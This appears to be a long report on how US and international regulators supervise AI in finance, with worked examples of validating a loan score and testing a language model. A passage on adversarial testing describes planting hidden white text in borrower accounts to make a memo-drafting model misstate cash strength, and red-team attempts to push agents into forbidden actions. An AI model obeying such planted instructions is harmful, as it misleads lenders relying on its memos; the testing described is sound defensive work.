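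One session at the CFTC's October 28 forum was to consider what CFTC requirements might apply when an AI agent acts for a market participant, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026). CFTC staff had said in a 2024 letter that existing requirements apply to any technology. That may well be right, but almost two years later the agency was still asking which ones apply to agents, which suggests that the existing rules give less specific guidance than the letter implied. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the chairman, Michael Selig, promised an approach that is "grounded" and mindful of the risks, and invited the industry's views.

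### The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the SEC decided that technology-neutral rules were not enough and proposed rules for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive data analytics, software that forecasts or steers what investors do. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* summarises the aim as stopping firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that harm them and benefit the firm.

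Suppose a brokerage app uses a model to choose which fund to show each customer first. Fund A pays the broker 0.25% a year and Fund B pays nothing, so a customer who puts $10,000 into Fund A earns the broker $25 a year. A model trained to maximise revenue will learn to show Fund A to anyone likely to click on it. Under the existing rules, an adviser can generally deal with this kind of conflict by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent. A broker making a recommendation has to do more, including writing policies to address its conflicts, but it can argue that the order of funds on a screen is not a recommendation. The SEC's proposal would have covered nearly any interaction with an investor. The firm would have had to test the model for conflicts before launch and periodically afterwards, and eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put the firm's interest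 first. In this example, it might have had to remove revenue from the model's objective.

The SEC proposal's weak point was its definition of the technology, which covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment behaviour. Critics complained that a spreadsheet could qualify, and two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal. AI is hard to define in rules because a narrow definition soon misses new tools, while a broad one includes older tools that nobody was worried about. A narrower proposal, limited to the conflict of interest itself, might have avoided this problem because it would have applied to a ranked list whether a model or a marketing manager had drawn it up.

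The SEC withdrew the proposal, along with 13 others, on 12 June 2025, effective 17 June. In its notice of withdrawal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it wrote that it did not intend to issue final rules. Swan and Appelman (2025) note in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that any further attempt would need a new proposal and another round of public comment.

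### What brokers and advisers still owe

The remaining duties vary considerably in how precisely they guide a firm. The Market Access Rule, which requires automatic checks on a broker's orders, is among the more precise. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, showed in 2012 why the rule exists. A faulty software update sent more than 4 million orders into the market while Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule.

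The rule suits AI well because a broker can block an order without understanding how it came about. Suppose an AI agent at the brokerage in our bank's group should buy 10,000 shares at $50, for $500,000, but orders 1,000,000 shares, for $50 million. A cap of $5 million per order would block it. The cap would not stop the agent from buying $500,000 of the wrong company's shares, so the broker needs other controls for errors in orders of ordinary size.

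An investment adviser's fiduciary duty is much broader. The adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives, and must not put its own interest first. A separate compliance rule requires written policies and an annual review of whether they work. Neither the duty nor the rule specifies how to test a model. In 2017 guidance on robo-advisers, which manage portfolios by algorithm, SEC staff suggested that these firms consider written policies for testing and backtesting their code, monitoring it after launch, and checking that changes do not harm clients. These steps amount to validation, although staff did not present them as requirements.

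Regulators can still use the general duties to penalize firms for poor control of their models. In January 2025 the quantitative fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges. Its employees had known since 2019 that weak access controls let people change the settings of its investment models without approval, but the firm did not fix the problem until 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the clients harmed. The SEC relied on the fiduciary duty and the compliance rule, without needing a rule about algorithms. However, those two provisions do not specify which access controls a firm should install.

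Record-keeping rules require a broker to keep the communications it sends about its business, generally for three years, including what its chatbot tells customers. They do not expressly require a record of the model's version, its settings or the instructions the broker wrote for it. Without these, an examiner who has every conversation might still be unable to reproduce one or determine why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

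### False claims about AI

In cases involving AI, the SEC has most visibly enforced the duty not to mislead. In March 2024 it settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their spending and social media data to make its algorithm better at picking investments. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC kept bringing such cases after its leadership changed. In April 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised over $42 million by promoting its AI while contract workers completed the purchases by hand.

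Technology-neutral rules are easy to apply to false claims about AI, because rules against false statements apply whatever the subject and investigators can compare a firm's marketing with its software. These cases provide little evidence about whether supervisors could spot a system that does roughly what the firm claims but does it badly.

The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities*, which have no legal force and cover the year to September 2026, extend beyond marketing. Examiners planned to check the accuracy of firms' statements about AI and whether firms have adequate policies and procedures to "monitor and/or supervise their use of AI technologies", as quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights, in areas including fraud detection, back-office work, money-laundering checks and trading. Staff did not say what makes a policy on AI adequate. For automated advice, examiners were to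 ask whether the algorithm's recommendations fit the client's profile and whether the firm's controls match what it has told investors. Mondaq's *SEC Division of Examinations Announces 2026 Exam Priorities* describes the list as the product of a re-evaluation under new leadership, with more weight on traditional subjects such as fiduciary standards and continued attention to AI.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) defended this restraint in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, a speech that gave only his own views. He placed AI in a line of tools that began with the telegraph and the ticker tape. He said firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them, and that the SEC "will not dictate which models firms must use". He accepted that opaque models make it harder to understand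 how decisions are reached, and that errors could spread quickly if many firms adopt the same tools.

Atkins's main historical example only partly supports neutrality. In the 1990s the SEC let electronic trading systems grow under staff letters that gave individual firms relief from the rules, and then wrote Regulation ATS specifically for those systems. Atkins praised that sequence, which suggests that neutrality is a sensible way to begin but that a regulator may still need more specific rules once it understands a technology.

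### What supervisors can see

GAO's report is the best public evidence on whether supervisors can tell if firms meet their duties. Between November 2023 and May 2025, its auditors reviewed laws, guidance and agency records. They interviewed officials from seven federal regulators and people from 21 other organisations, including trade bodies, consumer advocates, lenders and technology suppliers. They also compared the banking agencies' model guidance with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework and found that the two generally align. The credit union regulator's guidance was too limited in scope for the same comparison.

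GAO found that regulators oversee AI mainly through existing law, guidance and ordinary examinations. Officials at most of the agencies thought their powers were sufficient for now, and firms and trade groups generally agreed. These views are limited evidence, because the agencies were assessing themselves and few firms ask for more regulation. GAO also cautioned that its interviews do not generalise to all companies. Some of the same firms wanted regulators to clarify their expectations on explainability and on the reasons lenders give declined applicants, and some said that uncertainty about the rules had slowed their adoption of AI. This weakens the claim that existing duties guide firms well enough.

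When supervisors did look specifically at AI, they found problems:

- In 2023 the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers on how they govern and describe their AI. Most had no comprehensive policies for it, and several had misrepresented what they did with it.
- The OCC reviewed seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. It issued no formal findings, and many of the banks managed their AI models satisfactorily. But some had classed AI models as low risk, which could mean fewer evaluations and looser controls, and all seven gave limited information on how they checked for bias.

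The SEC sampled about 0.2% of the roughly 15,000 advisers it regulates and chose them partly to find candidates for closer examination, so the results may not be typical. Still, the exercise shows that examiners can learn a good deal about AI use when they look for it. In an ordinary examination, they look at AI only if their risk-based planning selects it, which is less likely if a bank has wrongly rated a model as low risk. CFTC officials told GAO that they were still planning their first reviews focused on AI.

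GAO also counted formal actions. The OCC had issued 17 matters requiring attention related to AI since fiscal year 2020, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had brought six enforcement actions since 2020, and the SEC had brought at least eight in 2023 and 2024. Low numbers can mean that firms behave well or that supervisors miss problems, and we cannot tell which from the counts alone. The OCC's figure will probably fall in any case, since the November 2026 rule set a higher threshold for formal findings. One of the bureau's cases, from 2022, concerned a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. Customers complain when they cannot reach their money, but nobody complains when a surveillance tool misses a wash trade.

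### Credit unions and their suppliers

GAO found the clearest gaps at the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions (lenders owned by their customers). NCUA's guidance on models, last updated in October 2016, covers only models of interest rate risk. NCUA officials said these had been the most common kind, but credit unions now also use models for lending, fraud detection and stress tests. GAO recommended that NCUA extend its guidance to more kinds of models and add detail on topics such as how to choose a model and how often to review policies. NCUA generally agreed, and said it would review sound practices elsewhere, such as the banking agencies' guidance, and provide clarity to examiners and credit unions. GAO replied that NCUA should still rewrite its own guidance.

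The recommendation remains open. In March 2026 NCUA told GAO that it had launched a web page of AI resources, and GAO concluded that the page might help credit unions adopt AI but was not detailed guidance on managing models. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced the guidance that NCUA's examiner guide had referred examiners to as a possible source of good practice. The replacement, SR 26-2, leaves out generative AI and is mainly for institutions with over $30 billion in assets, a size very few credit unions reach.

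NCUA also has no power to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. The banking agencies can examine certain services that outside companies perform for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. Congress temporarily gave NCUA a similar power ahead of the year 2000 computer problem and let it lapse at the end of 2001. In 2015 and again in 2025, GAO asked Congress to consider restoring it. This matters more for AI than for most technology because credit unions typically cannot afford to build their own AI systems.

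Suppose 60 credit unions buy the same loan score and each uses it to make 500 loans a year, of which about 15 (3%) normally default. The supplier then retrains the score badly, and the default rate rises to 4%. Each credit union now has about 20 defaults, but chance alone moves that number by about 4 in a typical year, so no manager or examiner would have good reason to blame the score. Across all 60, defaults rise from 900 to 1,200, when chance would account for a difference of about 30. An examiner at the supplier could see the fault at once. NCUA could in principle pool the results from its own examinations, but only if it knew which credit unions used the score and when the supplier had changed it.

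NCUA's chairman objected that the power to examine suppliers could reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions and create costs and risks for them. A small supplier might indeed choose not to serve credit unions rather than undergo a federal examination. GAO was not persuaded, and its case looks stronger where many credit unions depend on one supplier, since examining that supplier once takes less work than asking each credit union about a system it did not build. NCUA can still act against the credit union itself. For example, a regional director wrote to a credit union about weak governance of an AI-driven program that approved loans instantly without steps such as verifying income.

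### GAO's own accountability framework

GAO had published more concrete expectations for AI four years earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021). The framework sets out practices, and questions for auditors to ask, on governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO wrote it mainly for government, and no financial firm has to follow it.

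For performance, an organisation should document the parts of its system, choose metrics that are precise, consistent and reproducible, and test both the parts and the whole against them. It should also look for bias and define how people will supervise the system. For monitoring, it should plan regular checks, decide in advance how much drift in the data or the model it will accept, and record the results and any corrections. It should also periodically reassess whether the system is still useful and set conditions for expanding its use.

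A credit union could write a page of commitments for its loan score. These might say that predicted and actual default rates may differ by no more than one percentage point over a year, that a 10% change in applicants' average income triggers a review, and that the score may not be extended from car loans to mortgages without new tests. The credit union can check most of this against its own loan records, though with 500 loans a year it will need several years of them before a one-point gap means much. It depends on the supplier for documentation of the score's inner parts, and NCUA cannot compel the supplier to provide it.

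## What validation requires

The tests GAO suggests in its framework are part of what bankers call validation. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two banking agencies describe validation as evaluating whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and what its limits are. Bankers sometimes use the word for developer testing, internal audit or a supplier's benchmark scores, but none of these can replace validation.

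Developers test a model while they build it. The team behind our bank's loan score tries many versions on past loans, often with help from lending staff, and keeps the one that does best. By the end, the developers know the test data well and want their model to pass, so validators read their test records, repeat some of the tests and add their own. Internal auditors review the whole process. They generally do not repeat the validation, but might pull ten validation reports and check whether the bank fixed the faults listed in them.

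A benchmark score is a result on a standard set of questions, usually a public one. If a supplier reports that its language model gets 90% of accounting exam questions right, the bank has reason to shortlist the model but still doesn't know whether it can find the repayment conditions in a 60-page loan agreement. The agencies use "benchmarking" to mean something different: comparing one model's output with another's, which is a normal part of validation.

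### The parts of validation in SR 26-2

The agencies divide validation into three components. To assess conceptual soundness, validators examine the developers' design choices, assumptions and data, and how good the evidence for them is. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with actual outcomes. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

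Effective challenge, the independent criticism at the centre of the 2011 guidance, remains part of the text and applies throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. If the head of lending can safely ignore a validator who finds a real flaw, the validator is not providing effective challenge.

The three components come from the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, so a bank that validated its models well under it has little new to learn. Besides dropping the annual review, the agencies relaxed some of the expectations around these components. In 2011 they asked for validators with no stake in the model, but they now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank might therefore let one team of developers validate another team's model, although the agencies still warn about conflicts of interest between developing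 and validating models.

They also accept more reasons for using a model before validation is complete. The 2011 text allowed this mainly when data were lacking, whereas the new one gives "an urgent business need" as an example. A bank facing a new kind of fraud could use an unvalidated detection model, provided it tells the people who rely on the model about its limitations and considers controls such as a cap on its use.

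The most important change for machine learning concerns conceptual soundness. The agencies recognise that examining a model's theory suits some models, while for others it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. For example, no economic theory explains why a loan score should consist of 400 small decision trees, so validators can now assess such a model by these other methods.

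### Validating the loan score

Our bank's validators would start with a statement of the score's purpose, such as estimating the chance that an applicant for a loan under $50,000 will fall three payments behind within a year. This statement also limits how the bank can use the score. If the marketing department later wants to use it to set interest rates, the validators should reassess it, because a score accurate enough to sort applicants around a 6% cut-off may be too crude to price each loan.

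Validators next examine the data. The bank has records of 200,000 past loans, but it does not know whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. Loan officers may have approved low-income applicants only when they had strong references that nobody entered in the database. In that case, a model trained on those loans would learn that low-income borrowers repay well and would approve low-income applicants without references. Validators cannot fully correct this, but they can check how much new applicants differ from past borrowers and recommend human review for those who differ most.

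Validators look for inputs that the bank would not have had on the day of the application. If the records include the number of calls from the collections department, the model will predict defaults accurately in testing but fail in use, because that field will always be empty.

Then the validators question the design. They might ask why the developers chose gradient boosting over a simpler regression, why they defined default as three missed payments, and whether the estimate can fall when an applicant's debts rise and nothing else changes. If it can, the model has probably picked up noise, and the developers can retrain it with a constraint that prevents such drops.

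#### Discrimination and calibration

In statistics, discrimination is the ability to rank risky borrowers above safe ones. Unlawful discrimination against groups of people is a separate matter with its own tests. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher estimated probability of default than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with estimates of 9% and 3%, and three repaid, with estimates of 2%, 4% and 5%. The 9% estimate is higher than all three repayers' estimates and the 3% estimate is higher than one, so the defaulter ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs and the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

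Developers typically train the model on part of the data and hold back the rest. Our bank might train on 140,000 loans, hold back 30,000 from the same years (an out-of-sample test), and hold back the 30,000 most recent loans with known outcomes (an out-of-time test). If the AUC is 0.84 on the training loans, 0.79 out of sample and 0.77 out of time, the first drop is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has partly memorised its training examples. The small second drop suggests that borrowers have changed a little.

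Calibration is whether the estimates are right as numbers. A score could rank everyone perfectly and still put every probability at half its true level, and the bank would approve far too many loans. Validators sort the recent loans into bands and count:

| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 12,000 | 144 (1.2%) | 150 (1.3%) |
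| 2% to 4% | 10,000 | 290 (2.9%) | 301 (3.0%) |
| 4% to 6% | 5,000 | 245 (4.9%) | 330 (6.6%) |
| Above 6% | 3,000 | 270 (9.0%) | 285 (9.5%) |

Chance alone would explain the differences in three of the bands. In the band from 4% to 6%, chance would usually account for a gap of about 15 defaults either way, but the actual gap is 85. This is also the worst band for an error, because the bank declines applicants above 6%. Borrowers in the band default at 6.6%, so the bank is approving a group that its own policy would reject. If the average loan is $12,000 and the bank loses 60 cents on each defaulted dollar, the 85 extra defaults cost about $610,000. The developers could recalibrate the score by adjusting its estimates to match the observed rates, without changing how it ranks applicants.

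#### A challenger, limits and triggers

A challenger is an alternative model that validators compare with the one in use. Here they might build a plain regression with twelve inputs and have it approve 27,000 of the recent loans, the same number as the boosted trees. Suppose 841 of its approved borrowers defaulted, against 781 for the boosted trees. The more complex model avoids 60 defaults, worth about $430,000, and the bank has to decide whether that justifies a score that is harder to explain and monitor. Sometimes the simpler model is the better choice. In its June consultation draft, the Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The new model did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI one, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old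 one.

The validators' report should also list the conditions under which nobody should rely on the score. One might be that the applicant has less than a year of credit history, because the bank has only 900 past examples of such applicants. Another might be a recession, because the training data contain none.

Finally, the bank decides what will prompt a new review after launch. Defaults take up to a year to appear, so many lenders use the population stability index as an earlier signal. For each band of the score, they take the current share of applicants minus the share at launch, multiply it by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the current share to the launch share, and add up the results. If 40%, 33%, 17% and 10% of applicants fell into the four bands at launch, and the shares are now 25%, 33%, 24% and 18%, the index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means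 little change and a value above 0.25 means a major shift, so the bank should investigate a value of 0.14.

The index detects what the FSB calls data drift, in which the data behind a model stop fitting current circumstances. It can miss model drift, in which the applicants look the same but the link between inputs and outcome has changed. If borrowers start taking out a new kind of instalment debt that credit files leave out, someone with $5,000 of recorded debt is a worse risk than before, yet the index may not change. Because only outcomes can reveal this, the bank could add one trigger for early missed payments and another for any band where actual defaults exceed predicted defaults by 25% over a year. The 4% to 6% band would have set off the second trigger.

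### The FSB's practice on performance management

The FSB's ninth practice, on testing and monitoring, includes many of the same points for all types of AI and financial firms. The June draft details how firms might apply it. How often and how intensively a firm tests depends on the materiality and risk of the use, the system's complexity, autonomy and track record, and recent changes to the system or its environment.

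The Financial Stability Board names five common dimensions of performance, which lead to quite different tests for our bank's two systems.

| Dimension | Meaning in the June draft | Possible test of the loan score | Possible test of the memo drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close output comes to the target or the real outcome | Predicted against actual defaults | Share of figures that match the borrower's accounts |
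| Range of output | How widely results spread | Spread of estimates after retraining on different samples of loans | Spread of views on the same borrower |
| Robustness | Performance in new conditions | Loans from a region the bank has just entered | Accounts in an unfamiliar format |
| Stability | Reliability over time | AUC for each quarter | The same file again a week later |
| Sensitivity or stress | Effect of extreme inputs | An applicant whose income halves | Accounts with missing pages |

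Firms are expected to set a threshold for each relevant dimension that separates acceptable results from those that need investigation or indicate serious trouble. The FSB generally prefers that firms set thresholds before they see the results. If a bank measures 94% accuracy and then decides that 93% is enough, it has not really tested whether the system is accurate enough. A firm might redevelop or retire a system with poor results, and monitor one with mildly worrying results more closely.

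The FSB wants firms to judge the steps an AI agent takes as well as the result. Our bank's trading-desk agent might send a client the right price after searching another client's records, and a test that checked only prices would pass the agent.

An annex gives three examples of testing. In one, a firm tests a machine-learning model that detects fraud. The firm probes the model's limits, collects new outcomes to check for overfitting, tests for bias against groups of consumers, and watches for changes in how fraudsters behave. This is close to the validation of our loan score.

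The other two examples involve newer systems. One firm uses a language model to retrieve and summarise documents, including company prospectuses. Employees compare the output with the source documents and look for invented content. Specialists check the technical passages, and testers repeat queries hours or days apart. Another firm tries out a few agents on simple operational tasks. It tests each agent on everything it is allowed to do, and some staff try to get it to take forbidden actions, such as opening financial accounts.

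In both cases the firm approves the system only with tight restrictions. A human reviews everything the language model writes before it circulates inside the firm, and the firm keeps the agents away from customers, financial accounts and areas with legal or regulatory requirements. These restrictions seem right given the evidence the firms had. But the FSB does not say in either example how many documents staff checked or how many errors they tolerated, so another firm could copy the procedure and still not know whether its system had passed.

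### What breaks with a language model

SR 26-2 does not cover the memo drafter, but the bank still has to find out whether it works. Each of the three components of validation is hard to apply to the drafter.

The conceptual soundness of a supplier's language model is hard to assess because the bank did not choose the design and cannot see the training data. The supplier may have trained the model on billions of pages and may not disclose which ones. The bank can press the supplier for evidence, but it cannot check the data for gaps as it could with a dataset of 200,000 loans. The same model might also be used both to draft credit memos and to summarise complaints, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. A practical solution is for the bank to validate each use separately, so that it approves "drafting memos on companies with English-language accounts" rather than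 the model in general.

Outcomes analysis requires an outcome to compare the memo with. A borrower's default would not show whether the memo was well written, since good memos sometimes recommend loans that go bad. Some parts of a memo, such as last year's revenue, can be checked against a right answer, but there is none for a judgement such as management being "experienced but stretched".

The loan score was validated on unseen data, but this kind of test is also less certain for a language model. If the test questions were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote about a thousand new problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest showed little or no drop.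 A bank has a similar problem when it tests its memo drafter on the published accounts of well-known companies, because the model may have read about them in training. One check is to change a figure in the file. If the published revenue was $412 million and the file now shows $437 million, a model that reports $412 million is not using the figure in the file.

Ongoing monitoring is based on the assumption that the model stays the same while the world changes. But the supplier of a rented language model may change it, sometimes with little notice, and earlier test results then apply to a system the bank no longer uses. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the output considerably, as the FSB notes, so an employee who edits the bank's standard prompt has in effect altered the system.

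### What banks can test instead

A bank cannot validate a language model in the way it validates a loan score, but it can assemble evidence from four sources.

**Task-specific test sets.** The bank collects real examples of the job and writes down what a good answer must contain. For the memo drafter, it might take 200 of its own past credit files, which no supplier has seen, and list fifteen facts that each memo needs, such as revenue, total debt and the date of the next large repayment. The bank can then make 3,000 checks with clear answers instead of judging whether each memo is good overall. This is probably the most trustworthy of the four methods, but it covers only what the bank thought to list, so a memo could pass every check and still leave out a lawsuit that threatens the company. If staff keep adjusting the prompt until the memos for these 200 files come out well, the files have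 in effect become training examples and the bank needs new ones.

**Expert grading.** Loan officers can grade the quality of the drafts. The FSB's draft recommends evaluators from several disciplines. Experts disagree, though, and the bank should measure by how much. Suppose two officers grade the same 100 memos. They both accept 80, both reject 6, and split on the other 14. They agree on 86% of memos, but of the 20 that at least one officer rejected, both rejected only 6. A pass rate from either officer means little until they agree more closely on what makes a memo bad.

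**Model-graded tests.** A second language model can grade thousands of drafts cheaply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study, compared model graders with people who chose the better of two answers to general questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people about 85% of the time, while the people agreed with one another about 81% of the time. The graders also had biases, such as favoring longer answers or whichever answer came first. The percentages are out of date because models have improved greatly since 2023, and the study did not test credit memos. It makes sense to check the grader against the bank's own officers before relying on it.

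Checking the grading model against officers' grades can change the result a good deal. Suppose that on several hundred memos which officers have also graded, the model catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. The bank then runs it on 10,000 memos and it flags 300, or 3%. If *p* is the true share of faulty memos, the model should flag a share of 0.8*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 3% gives *p* of about 1.3%, less than half the uncorrected figure. So about 130 memos are faulty, of which the model caught roughly 100 and missed about 26, and nearly 200 of its 300 flags are false alarms.

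**Adversarial tests.** Testers try to make the system fail. For the memo drafter, they might hide a line of white text in a borrower's accounts telling it to describe the company's cash position as strong. A failure proves that a weakness exists, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the system is secure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined twelve published defences against similar attacks. Most had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks tailored to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. A bank should therefore ask how hard its testers tried and whether they knew how the defences worked.

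Some faults appear only when AI is used with real customers. *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026) draws its examples of good and poor practice partly from AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI in real markets with support from the FCA, the UK conduct regulator.

### What a sample of 500 documents can show

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read customers' documents and copy the important details into its systems. The model handles 40,000 documents a month. Staff compare a random sample of 500 with the model's output and find that it processed 490 entirely correctly, a measured accuracy of 98%.

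Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the bank needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, contains every true accuracy *p* reasonably compatible with the sample. Here, that means every *p* within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500) of 0.98, where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives about 96.4% to 98.9%. The error rate is therefore between about 1.1% and 3.6%, or roughly 440 to 1,460 errors a month at 40,000 documents, with a best estimate of 800.

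Whether this is good enough depends on what the bank does with the readings. If it uses them to file correspondence for later searches, each error means someone spends perhaps five minutes finding a misfiled letter. That adds up to 37 to 120 hours of work a month. The bank could reasonably accept this, especially if clerks used to make as many mistakes.

Suppose instead that the documents are payment instructions from business customers, averaging $20,000 each, and the bank pays based on the model's readings. Between 440 and 1,460 wrong readings a month would put $9 million to $29 million at risk. No bank should accept that, even though the model, the sample and the 98% accuracy are the same.

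Before giving up on the second use, the bank would want to know what kind of errors it found. If 3 of the 10 were wrong amounts or account numbers and the rest were misspelt street names, the serious error rate is 0.6%. With only three cases, the interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.7%, or 80 to 700 documents a month, which is still far too many.

A bigger sample would narrow the range without making the model any better. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 document in 10,000 has a serious error, staff would need to check about 30,000 documents and find no serious errors. It would take less work to add checks around the model, such as comparing every account number with the customer's list of known payees. If such checks stop 95% of the 440 to 1,460 errors, between 22 and 73 remain, and staff can concentrate on payments to new payees. The bank should then test the whole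 process, because payments depend on all of it.

The bank can reuse the same 500 documents when the supplier releases a new version. Suppose the new version reads 480 correctly. The bank should look at the documents that only one version reads correctly. If the new version fixes 4 old errors and makes 14 new ones, there are 18 such documents. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to stay on the old version, if the supplier allows it, while staff examine the 14 new errors.

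### How much testing is enough

Firms and supervisors often call for "robust" testing, but the word has at least two meanings. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board defines robustness, as a dimension of performance, as how well a system copes with new conditions. It also writes that large and complex firms may need "more robust practices", meaning stronger ones. In their 2011 model guidance, the banking agencies expected developers to demonstrate that a model was "robust and stable". In the passages on testing and validation in SR 26-2, they write of rigour instead.

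Only the FSB's definition can be turned into a test. Suppose 50 of the 500 documents were photographs that customers took with their phones, and the model correctly read 46 of those (92%) and 444 of the other 450 (98.7%). If the bank then launches a mobile app and the share of photographs rises from one in ten to four in ten, overall accuracy falls to 96%, and the bank should expect about 1,600 errors a month. That is more than the 1,460 at the top of the earlier range, although nobody has changed the model. The interval accounted for chance variation in sampling from one mix of documents, but not for a change in the mix. A bank that tested for robustness in the FSB's sense would have reported the two groups separately and monitored the share of photographs.

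None of these texts specifies how much testing is enough. Under SR 26-2, the rigour of testing should match a model's complexity and materiality, and the bank sets its own performance thresholds. The FSB also leaves thresholds to the firm. There is a good argument for this, because a single pass mark would be too strict for the filing system and far too loose for payments. Supervisors do set numbers when a use is narrow enough, as the CFTC did when it required margin to cover losses in 99% of cases. Reading payment instructions may one day be such a use. For now the bank has to choose the number, preferably before the test, and write down how many errors it can tolerate and what each one costs.

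## What explainability requires

Under SR 26-2, validators can use interpretability measures to assess a model whose design no theory explains, such as our bank's loan score, which uses 400 trees. Declined applicants and directors also need to understand the score. Applicants have a legal right to reasons, and directors are accountable for the system, though few of them could describe it. Validators, applicants and directors each need something different, and the terms for these needs are easy to confuse.

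### Explainability, interpretability, transparency and justification

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, defines explainability as how far a firm can account for a model's output in human terms, by answering a question such as "why did the model recommend declining this application?" It defines interpretability as how far a human can understand the model's inner workings. A decision tree with five questions is interpretable because a person can follow it from top to bottom. Nobody can do the same with a model that adds up the outputs of 400 trees, but a separate method can estimate which of the applicant's facts moved the total most, which is called a post hoc explanation. All interpretable models are explainable, but some explainable models, such as the one with 400 trees, are not interpretable.

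The Financial Stability Board's June draft defines transparency as the extent to which appropriate information about a system is available to the people concerned, including directors, customers and authorities. A bank could publish every decision tree in its loan-scoring model without helping applicants understand it, or use a very simple model without disclosing it to anyone.

A justification is a good reason for the decision itself. Suppose a lender declines everyone from three postcodes and prints this rule in its leaflets. The rule is interpretable, explainable and transparent, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone a loan and may well be illegal. By contrast, a fraud model that nobody can explain may be well justified if nine in ten of the payments it stops are fraudulent.

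Official usage varies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the two main terms almost the other way round, with explainability referring to how a system reached a decision and interpretability to why. For the FSB, interpretability is how easily someone can predict what a system will do. A bank whose policy requires "explainable AI" should therefore define the phrase. The FSB and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues both treat explainability as a matter of degree, so an examiner may well conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent".

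### Who needs which explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves overall, and a local one describes what drove a single output. Validators mostly need the first and customers the second. For our bank's loan score, the needs might look like this:

| Person | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Declined applicant | Why did you refuse me? | The few facts that counted most, in plain words |
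| Validator | Does the score use its inputs sensibly? | The main drivers across all applicants, and local explanations of odd cases |
| Director | What could go wrong, and who is responsible? | The score's purpose, its limits and the likely cost of errors |
| Examiner | Does the bank understand the score well enough to control it and obey the law? | The validators' evidence, and some refusals traced from application to letter |

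More detail does not always help. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. A complete description of a model's 400 decision trees would be accurate, but a director would learn more from a page stating that the score relies mainly on past missed payments and has never been through a recession.

Customers may also want to know that AI was involved. The FSB's draft does not require firms to disclose this in every case. Firms might tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, that AI may materially influence a decision about them, or that they have a right to an explanation or an appeal. Some firms might let customers opt out or ask a person to review the result.

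### What model guidance already implied

The Institute's paper starts from model guidance in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Few of these texts mention explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it implied in most of the requirements. Directors are supposed to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, logic and limitations, and validators have to judge whether it is conceptually sound. Staff who use the model should be able to question outputs that make no sense. All of this is difficult if nobody can explain how the model turns inputs into outputs.

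This guidance is hard to apply to deep neural networks and large language models because their many parameters interact, so no one can trace a result back to a few inputs. The usual grading of models by risk makes the problem worse, because complexity and uncertainty raise a model's rating and a higher rating brings more intensive review. As a result, the guidance requires the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

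Explaining a model is harder when it comes from a supplier. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside. Japan's supervisors accept that validation may have to rest on the best available information, but the Emirates' standards bar firms from treating a bought model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any rented language model.

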